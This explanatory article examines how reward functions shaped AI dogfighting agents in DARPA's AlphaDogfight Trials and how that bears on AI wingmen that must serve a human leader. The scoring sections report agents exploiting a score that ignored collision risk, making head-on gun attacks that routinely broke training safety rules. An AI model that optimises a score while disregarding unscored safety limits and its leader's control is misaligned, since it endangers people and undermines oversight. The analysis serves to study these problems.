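# Reward design for AI dogfighting agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials and DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme

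## The 2020 trials, the programme around them, and how an agent learns from reward

The AlphaDogfight Trials, held from November 2019 to August 2020, were a series of simulated air combat contests between artificial intelligence (AI) agents. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the US military, sponsored them, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the events. Eight teams each wrote software to fly a simulated F-16 fighter against a single opponent. In the final, an agent from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. The trials were a forerunner of a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which later put AI agents in control of a real F-16.

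Heron's agent and the runner-up, from Lockheed Martin, both learned to fight by reinforcement learning. Their designers wrote a reward function, a formula that gives the agent a number at each moment, and training adjusted the agent's flying to raise the total. Nobody scripted the turns or attacks. The tactics came from what the formula rewarded and from the opponents the agent faced in training, so the formula is the main place where designers could express a commander's wishes or fail to.

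### What a dogfight is

A dogfight is a fight between aircraft close enough for their pilots to see one another. The trials allowed only guns. A fighter's gun fires forward along the nose, so the pilot aims by pointing the whole aircraft. For most of a dogfight, both pilots turn hard, each trying to be the first to point their nose at the other aircraft.

The best position in a dogfight is behind the opponent, where the attacker can shoot and the opponent's gun points the other way. Pilots use the term "control zone" for the region behind an aircraft from which its pilot cannot shake off an attacker. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Lockheed's agent, describes this zone as roughly a cone spreading from the tail, 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees wide at 4,000. When two aircraft meet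 head-on, each has the other in front of its gun, so whichever one shoots is also a target.

### Why DARPA started with dogfights

In *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), its announcement of ACE, DARPA wrote that dogfights "should be rare in the future" and that it wanted to give pilots confidence in the machine. New fighter pilots learn to dogfight soon after they learn to take off, navigate and land, because practice fights improve their skills and help others come to trust them. An AI agent would train and earn trust in the same way. Once pilots trusted it, they could leave the manoeuvring to it and direct several uncrewed aircraft at once. According to DARPA's programme page, *ACE*, a human may set the strategy and choose targets and weapons, while the autonomous system handles the details of manoeuvre and engagement tactics.

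Dogfights also suited the technology because they have a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the physics of the aircraft limits what can happen. WorkScoop's *The AI warfighter is coming, and it starts with dogfighting* quotes ACE's first manager, the Air Force officer Dan Javorsek, calling a dogfight "a pretty simple problem to solve". DARPA thought getting a pilot to trust the result was harder.

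These two reasons do not fit together neatly. A clear outcome makes a fight easy to score, and a score is easy to turn into a reward, but trust depends on other things. Javorsek said in the 2019 announcement that the scenarios would get harder only after pilots were confident in the AI's "bounded, transparent and predictable behaviors". The trials' simulator scored damage, not those qualities.

### How an agent learns from reward

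In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The simulator then returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. Training changes the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

The state given to Lockheed's agent included the speed, attitude and relative position of both aircraft, with no sensor error. Its actions were settings for the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. The agent chose new settings 50 times per simulated second, so a full 300-second fight involved 15,000 choices.

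A good action now may pay off only later, so training looks at a sum of future rewards rather than at the next one alone:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward t steps from now, and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. Pope and colleagues set γ at 0.99. For their flying policies, which ran at 50 steps a second, a reward one second away was worth about 61 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away less than 1 per cent. Discounting this steep can favour quick damage over slow positioning, unless the reward function rewards position directly. Their agent also had a supervising policy that chose among three flying policies ten times a second. At the same γ, a reward ten seconds away kept about 37 per cent of its value for the supervisor.

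The agent must also try actions that have not yet earned a reward, or it will settle on the first thing that works. Lockheed's training method, soft actor-critic, encouraged this by adding a bonus for keeping its choice of actions varied.

The simulator's own score is the obvious reward for a dogfight, but it is sparse, meaning that the agent almost never receives any. The simulator counted damage only while the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide ahead of the nose. That cone covers about one thirteen-thousandth of all the directions in which an opponent could lie, so an untrained agent, which moves its controls more or less at random, will seldom hold another jet inside it. The environment gave no reward for flying smoothly or getting closer, which left such an agent with almost nothing to learn from.

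Developers commonly get round this in two ways. A shaped reward adds smaller rewards for progress, such as pointing more nearly at the opponent. A curriculum starts the agent on easier tasks and moves by stages to the real one. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, APL's account of the project, warn that shaping often rewards behaviour that nobody intended or that goes against the spirit of the game. It also narrows the search, because the developer has already specified part of the solution. They trained APL's agents with a curriculum, and they argue that a well-designed one can make shaping unnecessary. Lockheed's team did shape its rewards. The simulator needed so much computing that the agent had to learn from fewer fights, and shaping let the team build in what fighter pilots knew.

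The agent also needs opponents, and in self-play it fights copies of itself. DeMay and colleagues describe how APL's training system kept a store of past versions and set the newest one against them, choosing stronger opponents more often. When the new version won often enough, the system added a frozen copy to the store and continued training. Heron did something similar on a larger scale. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final, Heron's agent trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents that differed in their reward structures, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Heron counted at least four billion training examples.

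Self-play is good at producing an agent that is hard to beat, but it doesn't teach the agent how to be a good partner, because a one-against-one simulator has no partner in it.

### From kickoff to the final

DARPA chose eight teams from a larger pool of applicants. The teams were Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Aurora Flight Sciences, PhysicsAI, SoarTech, Perspecta Labs, EpiSci and the Georgia Tech Research Institute, and they ranged in size from one of the largest defence contractors to a firm of four people. There was no prize money, but Javorsek called the chance to fight a human pilot the "grand prize". DARPA (2019) described the trials as related to ACE but not formally part of it.

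The project started on 30 September 2019. In the first trial, on 19 November, and the second, on 28 January 2020, the teams' agents flew against opponents that APL had developed. The simplest flew straight and level at a fixed speed. A scripted opponent changed tactics as the fight changed, for example by slowing sharply to make an attacker behind it overshoot. The most advanced had learned by self-play. At the first trial, the teams' agents struggled just to fly the aircraft. Javorsek told Aviation Week that by the second, pilots thought they saw something a lot like basic fighter manoeuvres, the standard turns that students learn.

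DARPA had planned to hold the final near Las Vegas in March 2020, before an audience of fighter pilots, but the pandemic prevented this. APL added an online round on 18 May, in which the teams fought each other for the first time, and then broadcast the final from its laboratory in Maryland on 18–20 August.

On the first day of the final, the competing agents fought APL's agents, and on the second they fought each other in a round robin. The top four went through to a knockout on the third day, where each match had 20 fights from neutral starting positions. The knockout scores below count kills. DeMay and colleagues report these scores and Heron's result against the pilot, and Pope and colleagues report Lockheed's match against a pilot.

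| Match | Result |
|---|---|
| Semi-final: Lockheed Martin v PhysicsAI | 13–2 |
| Semi-final: Heron Systems v Aurora | 17–2 |
| Final: Heron Systems v Lockheed Martin | 16–4 |
| Heron Systems v F-16 pilot "Banger" | 5–0 |
| Lockheed Martin v a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course | 5–0 |

The pilot, call sign "Banger", had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Weapons Instructor Course, the Air Force's advanced school for instructors. Heron's agent, Falco, won mostly with fast, very accurate gun attacks from in front, which the rules for practice air combat restrict. Banger lasted longest in the fifth fight, after changing tactics and taking the fight down towards the hard deck, the altitude of 1,000 feet below which an aircraft lost. This was sensible, because Heron's agents had gone below the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier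 trials, according to its lead developer, Benjamin Bell. Heron had since trained its agents to avoid this, and Falco stayed above the hard deck.

The conditions favoured each side in different ways. Falco had perfect information about both aircraft, while Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and had to find the opponent by eye, helped by a simplified display. Banger felt none of the acceleration of a real turning fight. Banger could also adapt between fights, but the organisers did not let the agents learn during the event.

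For DARPA, the result met the goal, which Javorsek said in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) was "to earn the respect of a fighter pilot". Banger said afterwards that it would show "a lack of integrity" to deny trusting the AI's fine control and its ability to get kills. He respected its marksmanship, but that is less than wanting it as a wingman, an aircraft that supports a flight leader and acts under that leader's direction.

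Heron's 5–0 win over a human pilot is weak evidence about reward design. Lockheed's agent also beat a Weapons Instructor Course graduate 5–0, and it had learned from a different reward, which partly rewarded getting behind the opponent, so the 5–0 results don't show which reward was better. Five fights is also a small sample: an agent with only a 55 per cent chance of winning each fight would win all five about one time in twenty. Heron's 16–4 win over Lockheed is better evidence that its agent was stronger, but the two agents differed in much besides their rewards. For instance, Heron's agent adjusted its controls about 10 times a second, compared with 50 for Lockheed's, and Bell credited much of its aim to that smoother control.

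### From the simulator to production aircraft

The main steps since then, with the start of ACE for reference:

- **May 2019:** DARPA announces ACE.
- **November 2020:** DARPA (2020) hires five companies, Heron among them, to extend the agents to two-against-one and two-against-two fights.
- **November 2022:** DARPA invites bids for Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), a programme on combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range, as DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022) reported.
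- **December 2022:** ACE agents fly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, with a safety pilot aboard, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).
- **2023–2024:** The X-62A, under AI control, flies practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.
- **June 2026:** The Air Force orders its first collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters, from General Atomics and Anduril. Six companies will compete on the software that flies them, Scanlon (2026), in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, reported.
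- **July 2026:** DARPA (2026) announces the first AIR flight tests, with an AI agent flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit.
- **September 2026:** The Air Force now plans for at least 500 collaborative combat aircraft by 2032, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*.
- **November 2026:** General Atomics' aircraft fires a missile at a digital target, as Anduril's had in July, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

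The first item in this list leads fairly directly to the last. James Valpiani, who managed AIR until July 2026, told Aerospace America that the plan is to pass its agents to the collaborative combat aircraft programme once their test flights are done. Those aircraft will support a human leader, which the 2020 agents never had to do. Did the rewards used to train the dogfighting agents and their successors encourage what a commander would want from a wingman?

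## Stating what a commander wants from a wingman

The US Air Force has written down much of what it expects of a wingman, but in several documents that carry different weight. They cover a wingman's duties to the flight leader and the mission, tactical doctrine (advice on how to win a fight), and training rules (mandatory safety rules for practice air combat). An agent can do badly on one of these and well on another. For example, the head-on gun attacks in the 2020 final broke the training rules, but that doesn't show whether they were bad tactics or how the agent would treat a flight leader.

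### What a wingman owes the leader

The U.S. Air Force's *T-38C Employment Fundamentals/Introduction to Fighter Fundamentals (IFF)* (2024), the reference text for pilots learning to fly fighters, lists a wingman's main duties. The basic fighting unit is a pair of aircraft under one leader, and two pairs make up the usual combat formation. A wingman's main duty is to fly in formation with the leader and support them. Wingmen also watch for threats, avoid colliding with the rest of the flight and back up the leader's navigation. They attack when the briefing calls for it or the leader tells them to, and they support the leader's attacks.

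Wingmen must hold their assigned position until the leader orders or approves a change, so whether a wingman should attack depends on what the leader wants at that moment. A wingman who leaves that position without approval to chase an enemy has failed in this duty, even if the chase ends in a kill.

Formation is the easiest duty to put into numbers. In the standard side-by-side formation, the wingman flies 4,000 to 6,000 feet to the side of the leader, no more than 10 degrees behind, and up to 2,000 feet above or below. According to the text, the wingman should first draw abreast of the leader, then correct the distance to the side, and finally adjust the height. A designer could easily turn these rules into a reward. But the formation is mainly meant to let the pair spot an attacker before it can shoot at either of them, and a wingman could hold the position perfectly without ever looking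 behind the leader.

Much of the rest is communication. Under the U.S. Air Force's *F-16—Operations Procedures* (2026), pilots must tell the leader immediately if they cannot carry out a basic responsibility. The procedure for losing sight of another aircraft in the flight shows how this works:

- The pilot calls "blind" and gives an altitude to the nearest hundred feet.
- If the other pilot can see the caller, they say so and guide the caller's eyes back to them.
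- If neither can see the other, the leader directs them to different altitudes, at least 500 feet apart, or 1,000 feet apart when they are more than 5,000 feet above the ground.
- If nobody answers in time, the caller turns away from the other aircraft's last known position, and climbs or descends if necessary.

Responsibility for avoiding a collision normally belongs to the wingman, but it passes to the leader when the wingman is busy fighting, has their eyes fixed on an enemy or has called "blind". A wingman that flew well but never reported its difficulties would leave the leader unaware that this responsibility had passed to them.

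Wingmen obey the leader, but in the fighter training text the U.S. Air Force also expects a good wingman to question the leader when something is unclear, or when a question could prevent a breach of safety or of the rules. The leader remains responsible for what the flight does, and it is hard to accept responsibility for a wingman whose actions the leader can't predict.

Finally, a wingman must stop when told to. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), the instruction in force at the August 2020 final, provides two calls for practice fights. "Knock it off" ends the whole exercise. Pilots use it when a dangerous situation is developing, when an outside aircraft enters the area, or when somebody has lost track of the situation. Everyone must then acknowledge the call, stop manoeuvring, move onto paths that do not conflict and go to a safe altitude. They need verbal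 clearance before starting again. "Terminate" stops one fight within a larger exercise, for instance because an aircraft has come too close without creating a danger. A pilot can also signal "terminate" by rocking the wings.

To obey these calls, an agent has to recognise a radio call or a wing rock, cease fire, and then fly safely in a situation where nothing it learned about winning applies.

### Commander's intent

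The leader's orders serve a larger purpose set by higher command. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. In Air Force doctrine it is part of mission command, in which commanders explain what they want achieved and why, and leave much of the method to the people who carry it out. Intent matters most when the plan breaks down or the radio fails, because a pilot who knows the purpose can still make a sensible choice.

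Suppose two fighters are escorting a tanker and an enemy fighter turns away. If the commander wants to get the tanker home, the wingman should probably let the enemy go. If the commander wants to destroy as many enemy fighters as possible before a larger attack, the wingman should perhaps chase it. The speeds, angles and distances could be identical in both cases, so an agent that observes only those quantities could not tell the two missions apart.

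The U.S. Air Force requires F-16 flight leaders to start briefing at least an hour and a half before take-off and to cover the mission's priorities, the significant rules and each pilot's responsibilities. A leader can change parts of the mission in the air as long as the change is safe and every member of the flight acknowledges it.

Designers choose the reward function before or during training, and only the resulting policy goes into the aircraft. A commander who wants different behaviour on the morning of a mission cannot get it by editing the reward unless there is time to retrain the agent.

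Designers can partly get round this by giving the policy an extra input that describes the mission, such as "protect the tanker", and varying the reward to match during training. The agent then learns different behaviour for different missions, and a leader can switch between them in flight. But the designers must still have anticipated the mission, or something close to it, and commander's intent is most useful in situations that nobody planned for.

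Fighter pilots have something that resembles a reward function. According to the U.S. Air Force's fighter training text, a valid mission objective has three parts: what the pilot will do, the conditions at the start, and a standard for how well the pilot must do it. A standard might be to meet the criteria for a valid kill, or to judge a distance to within 500 feet.

A standard like this differs from a reward in two ways. First, it is a pass mark, and a pilot who has met it gains nothing by going further. A learning agent tries to raise its total reward without limit, so if the reward increases with every bit of extra damage, the agent will keep trying to do more, possibly neglecting things that the reward leaves out. Second, instructors also consider how the pilot got the result. According to the text, an acceptable result may owe more to luck, or to a gross error by the adversary, than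 to correct flying, and instructors should work out why each mistake happened. A reward that depends only on the outcome is the same for a lucky win as for a well-flown one. Luck should average out over many training fights, but an opponent's errors will not if the agent keeps meeting opponents who make the same ones.

### The control zone and the advice on how to win

Under tactical doctrine, pilots should get into a good position before they shoot. The control zone behind the opponent is the clearest example. According to the text, an attacking pilot should first gain and keep a position on the opponent's turn circle, the path the opponent traces while turning, with an energy advantage, and then make the kill when a weapon becomes available.

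Energy here means combined speed and height. A pilot can trade one for the other, and hard turning uses up both. The text presents much of dogfighting as a choice between keeping energy and using it to point the nose. An attacker generally saves energy until it has a shot that is likely to kill. A defender under threat has to use energy to spoil the shot, and then tries to regain it.

As a result, a pilot who is following the doctrine will often not be pointing at the opponent. The text describes three choices:

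| Where the attacker points | Name | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead of the opponent | Lead pursuit | Closes the distance fastest; pilots use it to fire the gun |
| At the opponent | Pure pursuit | Closes more moderately; useful for some missiles |
| Behind the opponent | Lag pursuit | Slows the approach and makes room to turn |

An attacker who keeps pointing straight at a turning opponent eventually runs out of energy or has to point behind the opponent to avoid a collision. Pointing behind the opponent, called lag pursuit, gives up the chance of a shot now for a better position later, although too much of it takes the pressure off the opponent. So the angle between an aircraft's nose and its target at one instant is a poor guide to whether the pilot is fighting well.

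This advice has less authority than the duties or the training rules. The U.S. Air Force states that the text is not directive, and it expects better methods to emerge. An agent that wins without entering the control zone has therefore not violated an order.

Some of the advice also reflects human limits. One of the three basic principles is "Lose Sight, Lose the Fight", because a pilot can lose sight of an aircraft within seconds when seeing it from the front or back. An agent with perfect information about its opponent, like those in the trials, doesn't have this problem and might reasonably fight differently. An agent in a real aircraft, with imperfect sensors, may still need the advice. The control zone's other advantage, being out of the opponent's line of fire, applies equally to machines and people.

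### The training rules and the 135-degree limit

Training rules, by contrast, are compulsory. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) defines them as peacetime rules, procedures and standards whose violation jeopardises flight safety. The Air Force issued this manual, AFMAN 11-214, on 29 November 2022, just before AI agents first flew the X-62A, to replace its July 2020 instruction. The F-16 procedures of April 2026 still refer pilots to AFMAN 11-214.

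The rules that matter most here are the same in both editions, down to the paragraph numbers:

- Paragraph 4.2.10.4 sets a minimum distance of 500 feet between aircraft during air-to-air manoeuvring. Pilots call this the 500-foot bubble. It grows to 1,000 feet at night, in bad weather and for some students and types of aircraft.
- Paragraph 4.2.10.7 covers aircraft that meet head-on. Each pilot keeps to the right unless that would make their paths cross, and the one whose nose is higher tries to pass above.
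- Paragraph 4.2.10.8.2 tells attackers to stop any gun attack "exceeding 135 degrees aspect inside 9,000 feet slant range". Slant range is the straight-line distance between the aircraft.

"Aspect" is the Air Force's word for the adverse angle, the angle between the target's tail and the attacker. On a clock face seen from above, with the target at the centre and flying towards 12, an attacker directly behind the target is at 6 o'clock, where the angle is zero. The angle is 90 degrees at 3 or 9 o'clock, level with the target's wings, and 180 degrees at 12, straight ahead of the target.

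The limit of 135 degrees falls halfway between 1 and 2 and halfway between 10 and 11 on the dial. These points mark off a quarter of the dial, 45 degrees to either side of the target's nose. A pilot may not make a gun attack from inside that quarter within 9,000 feet. In three dimensions the quarter becomes a cone, which covers about 15 per cent of the directions from which an attacker could come. Every scoring shot in the trials came from within 3,000 feet, so any from inside the cone would have broken this rule in a practice fight.

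The limit is meant to prevent collisions. When two aircraft are flying towards each other, aiming the gun puts them close to a collision course. If each is flying at 400 miles an hour, the gap shrinks by about 1,170 feet every second. They would reach the edge of the 500-foot bubble in a little over seven seconds from 9,000 feet apart, and in about two seconds from 3,000 feet. An attacker approaching from behind, 50 miles an hour faster than its target, would take more than half a minute from 3,000 feet.

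The way the U.S. Air Force wrote the rule supports this reading. It put the rule under the heading "Separation of Aircraft", next to a similar limit on head-on missile attacks, and made an exception for fights between fighters and helicopters in which everyone stays within their assigned altitude band. Those bands already keep the aircraft apart, so the ban on shooting from the front is unnecessary. The exception would make little sense if the Air Force had banned the shot because it was bad tactics.

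Other rules restrict practice fights at low altitude. Pilots may manoeuvre without restriction only above 5,000 feet over the ground, five times the height of the trials' hard deck. Below 5,000 feet they can still fight, but they normally have to stop once the defender has turned through 180 degrees.

Senior operations officers can waive many of these rules for a limited time, including the 500-foot bubble and the 135-degree limit. Pilots may also use their judgement in situations that the rules do not clearly cover. A designer who builds either of those two rules into an agent as an absolute limit would make it stricter for the agent than it is for pilots.

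The U.S. Air Force wrote the manual for aircrew and the people who direct them, and its section on uncrewed aircraft is about remotely piloted ones. It requires more separation from these than from crewed aircraft, with a minimum of 1,000 feet even when a crewed aircraft has both radio and visual contact with one. If a remotely piloted aircraft loses its link to the ground, it flies a preprogrammed route, and crewed aircraft move further away. The route makes the aircraft predictable when control fails, but an agent that chooses its own manoeuvres in a dogfight needs some other way to be predictable.

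### What changes against a real enemy

Training rules apply in peacetime. In war, rules of engagement set out when US forces may start or continue combat, but their definition does not replace the 500-foot bubble with another distance.

The US Navy, which also bans head-on gun attacks in training, tells pilots more explicitly that they must weigh the 500-foot bubble differently against a real enemy. On this view, the distance is a fixed limit in training but one of several risks in combat. A pilot might reasonably pass closer than 500 feet when about to lose, but would have little reason to when winning.

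The U.S. Air Force's fighter training text is stricter about collision itself. It lists "Never hit anything in the air" among a pilot's top priorities and names the adversary as one of the things not to hit. It says that the order of these priorities may shift but that they never go away completely. The Navy's advice is compatible with this, since a pilot can come within 500 feet of another aircraft without hitting it. Neither specifies how much risk of collision a kill is worth, so a designer has to put a number on that, even if only implicitly by leaving collision risk out of the reward.

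According to the same text, pilots under stress fall back on the habits they formed in training, which they cannot turn on and off at will. A learned policy is more flexible in this respect, because engineers can load one version for combat and another, with peacetime rules added, for exercises. But human pilots would then come to trust behaviour in exercises that differs from what they will get in combat. If the Air Force uses a single version, someone must decide which peacetime limits should still apply in war.

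The following seven requirements draw on all three kinds of guidance and are specific enough to compare with a reward function, a fight or a flight test.

1. The agent defeats the opponent when doing so serves the mission. This applies in training and in war, but a practice kill is worth less than getting everyone home, and in war the rules of engagement decide whether the agent may attack at all.

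2. The agent survives. In peacetime, the Air Force puts no mission above a safe return. In war, bringing the aircraft home is still a major part of the mission. The Air Force wrote these priorities for aircraft with pilots aboard, which leaves open how much risk an uncrewed wingman should take to protect a crewed leader.

3. The agent avoids colliding with the opponent. The 500-foot bubble and the 135-degree limit bind only in training. Avoiding the collision itself remains a priority in war, but there is no agreed figure for how close is too close.

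4. The agent does not hit friendly aircraft, either by flying into them or by shooting them. This binds at all times. In war, the rules of engagement include criteria for identifying a target before attacking it.

5. The agent supports its leader by holding formation, watching for threats, reporting problems and attacking when told to. This binds in both settings. The Air Force gives distances for formation, but the value of the other kinds of support depends on what the leader needs.

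6. The leader can redirect the agent or call it off. The leader's authority holds in both settings. "Knock it off" belongs to training, and the fighter training text warns pilots that they will not have the option of calling it in combat. An order to leave one target for another, or to rejoin the leader, still has to work there.

7. The agent behaves predictably. Its own leader needs this in training and in war. Towards an opponent, the duty is narrower: in practice fights, defenders who have lost sight of the attacker and lost track of the situation must manoeuvre predictably. Against a real enemy, predictability would be a weakness. The 2022 manual's glossary does not define the word, so anyone who wants to test for it must first decide who should be able to predict the agent, and how far ahead.

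## How the simulator scored a fight

Each team chose its own training reward, but the organisers judged every agent by the same score. The simulator tracked the damage each aircraft did to the other and used it to decide who won. This score measured two of the things a leader wants from a wingman, defeating the opponent and surviving, though it measured survival only loosely.

### Damage, wins and draws

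A simulated F-16 damaged its opponent, without firing bullets, whenever the opponent was inside its weapons engagement zone, a narrow cone that ran from 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of the nose. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on Lockheed's agent, gives the cone an aperture of 2 degrees, but Aviation Week calls it a 1-degree cone. Both are probably describing the same cone, 2 degrees across, with its edge 1 degree from the centre line. Lockheed's training reward for a shot also switched on at a track angle of 1 degree.

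Each aircraft started with a health of 1. While it was in the other's cone at a distance of d feet, it lost health at this rate:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

The rate rises from zero at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet, then drops to zero at any closer range. The last column below gives the greatest distance the opponent's centre could be from the attacker's centre line.

| Distance (feet) | Damage per second | Steady aim needed for a kill | Largest aiming error |
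|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.2 | 5 seconds | 44 feet |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 2.5 seconds | 35 feet |
| 1,500 | 0.6 | 1.7 seconds | 26 feet |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.25 seconds | 17 feet |
| 500 | 1.0 | 1 second | 9 feet |

The damage formula included distance but not the adverse angle, so a shot from the front did as much damage as a shot from behind at the same distance. Getting into the control zone helped an agent only indirectly, by preventing its opponent from shooting back.

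An aircraft won when its opponent's health reached zero, either because the opponent took enough damage or because it flew below the hard deck at 1,000 feet. If both aircraft were still alive after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw. In 300 test fights against three opponents, the agent that Lockheed entered in the final won 191, lost 57, and neither won nor lost the other 52. Only eight of the wins came from an opponent going below the hard deck.

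The simulator also returned a reward that teams could train on, which depended on more than who won. Pope and colleagues describe it as the area under the curve of the opponent's damage over time, averaged over the 300 seconds. It was zero if the agent's own aircraft was destroyed. If a dead opponent counts as fully damaged for the rest of the 300 seconds, a kill after 20 seconds earns about 0.93 and a kill after 200 seconds earns about 0.33. Training on this reward alone would therefore have encouraged an agent to kill quickly.

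### One head-on pass

The following is an original calculation from the damage formula, not a figure that APL or the teams reported. Suppose two fighters fly straight at each other with a closing speed of 1,350 feet per second, or about 460 miles an hour each. They cross the 2,500 feet between the far and near ends of the zone in 1.85 seconds. During that time the damage rate climbs steadily from 0 to 1 per second, so it averages one half. An aircraft that holds its aim all the way in therefore deals

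½ × 2,500 / 1,350 = 1,250 / 1,350 ≈ 0.93

That is 93 per cent of the opponent's health in under two seconds. At other closing speeds, the damage as a fraction of full health is 1,250 divided by the speed in feet per second. A single pass therefore destroys the opponent if the closing speed is below 1,250 feet per second, or about 425 miles an hour for each aircraft.

An attacker 1,500 feet behind its opponent also needs a little under two seconds of steady aim for a kill. But reaching that position may take many turns against a good opponent, whereas two aircraft that start on equal terms can simply turn towards each other.

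Most of the damage in a head-on pass comes at the end. At 1,350 feet per second, closing from 1,000 feet to 500 feet takes 0.37 seconds and accounts for 36 per cent of the total, so an agent that breaks off early misses the most damaging part of the pass. This seems to have hurt Lockheed's agent in the final. According to Pope and colleagues, it scored 7 per cent more shots than Heron's, but its shots came from further away on average and each did less damage.

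Both aircraft can attack like this at once. If two agents close at 1,200 feet per second with perfect aim, they destroy each other at the same moment, about 550 feet apart. If one of them loses its aim for a tenth of a second at around 1,000 feet, it deals 0.08 less damage, and its opponent survives with 8 per cent of its health and wins.

Bell described Heron's fights with Lockheed similarly. The two aircraft pointed at each other and both did damage, but Heron's agent pulled ahead in the fractions of a second when Lockheed's was off target. This small advantage in aim was enough to win fights in which both aircraft would otherwise have been destroyed. Pope and colleagues report that Heron's agent often finished with only a little health left.

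### What the score left out

The simulator left out many of the dangers and losses that a head-on attack can bring, and everything involving other friendly aircraft. The table matches each omission to what a leader wants from a wingman.

| Left out of the score | What this made cheap | What a leader wants |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions | Holding a head-on attack until the last moment | No collision with the opponent |
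| Ammunition, trigger timing and the flight of bullets | Firing at every chance, however brief | Kills that serve the mission, with ammunition left for the rest of it |
| Sensor error | Very fine aim, and never losing sight of the opponent | A lookout who reports problems |
| The effect of g-forces on a pilot | Long, hard turns | Support for a leader who has to endure the same turns |
| Damage to the winner | Trading hits | Survival |
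| Other friendly aircraft | Shooting and turning without checking who is nearby | No harm to friends |
| A leader | Attending only to the opponent | Support, obedience to a call to stop, and predictable flying |
| Anything after the fight | Using up fuel, speed and height for a kill | A finished mission and a safe return |

The first omission did the most to make the head-on attack attractive. An aircraft could lose all its health to the opponent's fire or to the hard deck, but it lost none for a near miss. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Heron's agent sometimes veered away within 100 feet of a mid-air collision. The article also gives a combat reason for keeping 500 feet away: a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the wreckage and suck metal into the engine. In the trials, the fight ended as soon as the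 opponent was destroyed, so there was no wreckage to avoid.

The zone's inner edge was at 500 feet, the same distance as the bubble in the training rules, so an agent gained nothing by shooting from inside the bubble. It gained the most by shooting from just outside it. In the head-on pass above, an aircraft that holds its aim until 500 feet is then less than four-tenths of a second from its opponent, far too late to stay out of the bubble.

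By a rough calculation, a pass at a closing speed of 1,350 feet per second does 93 per cent damage without the bubble, and would have done far less if the bubble had been enforced. An aircraft turning at 9 g needs about 1.9 seconds to move 500 feet sideways, so it would have to start turning about 2,500 feet from its opponent, when it had done only 4 per cent damage. If both aircraft turned away in opposite directions, each could wait until about 1,800 feet and would have done 22 per cent. A real aircraft would have to start turning earlier, and so would do less damage, because it takes time to roll into a turn.

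The hard deck was the one flight safety limit that the organisers put in the score. Heron's agents broke it often at first, and Heron then trained them to stay above it. The organisers did not score the bubble or the 135-degree limit on gun attacks, and both aircraft in the final match "were violating routinely", Javorsek told Aviation Week. This suggests that the agents could learn a safety limit when breaking it lost them the fight, although the comparison was not a controlled experiment.

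### A gun that was more like a laser

Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won*, described the simulated weapon as "essentially a laser beam". It did damage immediately and had unlimited ammunition, and the agent did not have to decide when to fire.

The simulator awarded damage for pointing at the opponent's current position. Real bullets take time to arrive, so a pilot aims ahead of a turning opponent. An aircraft crossing in front of the attacker at 400 miles an hour moves nearly 60 feet in a tenth of a second. An agent trained on this score would therefore have to learn to aim ahead before it could use a real gun. The gap between the two aiming points is smallest head-on, where the opponent hardly moves across the attacker's view, and largest from the side.

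Later researchers have modelled weapons in several ways, which favour different tactics. *TempFuser* (2023), a study of learned dogfighting manoeuvres, kept a damage zone from 500 to 3,000 feet. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a much larger zone, 3.5 kilometres long and 8 degrees wide. An aircraft inside it has an 80 per cent chance of being destroyed at each simulation step, so the agent that points its nose first will usually win and has little reason to get closer. In the trials, an agent that pointed first at 3,000 feet gained almost nothing until it got closer.

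Other designs make weapons scarce. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes the remaining ammunition in the reward for a kill. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (Jung, Son and colleagues, 2026) treats weapons as a limited resource, and its agent has to plan its next manoeuvre around what it has used. Both approaches give an agent some reason to pass up a poor shot, which the trials' score never did.

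### Perfect sight and painless turns

Every agent had perfect information about its opponent, including the opponent's remaining health. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* notes that an AI in a real aircraft would not always have such precise knowledge. Even small errors in that knowledge would matter because the cone was so narrow. At 1,000 feet, an agent that misjudged its opponent's position by 18 feet to one side would miss.

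Because agents had perfect information, they also never had to search the sky or report that they had lost sight of another aircraft, which are a large part of a wingman's job. The human pilot had some unrealistic help too, from an icon that pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view and a display that flashed red while the opponent was scoring.

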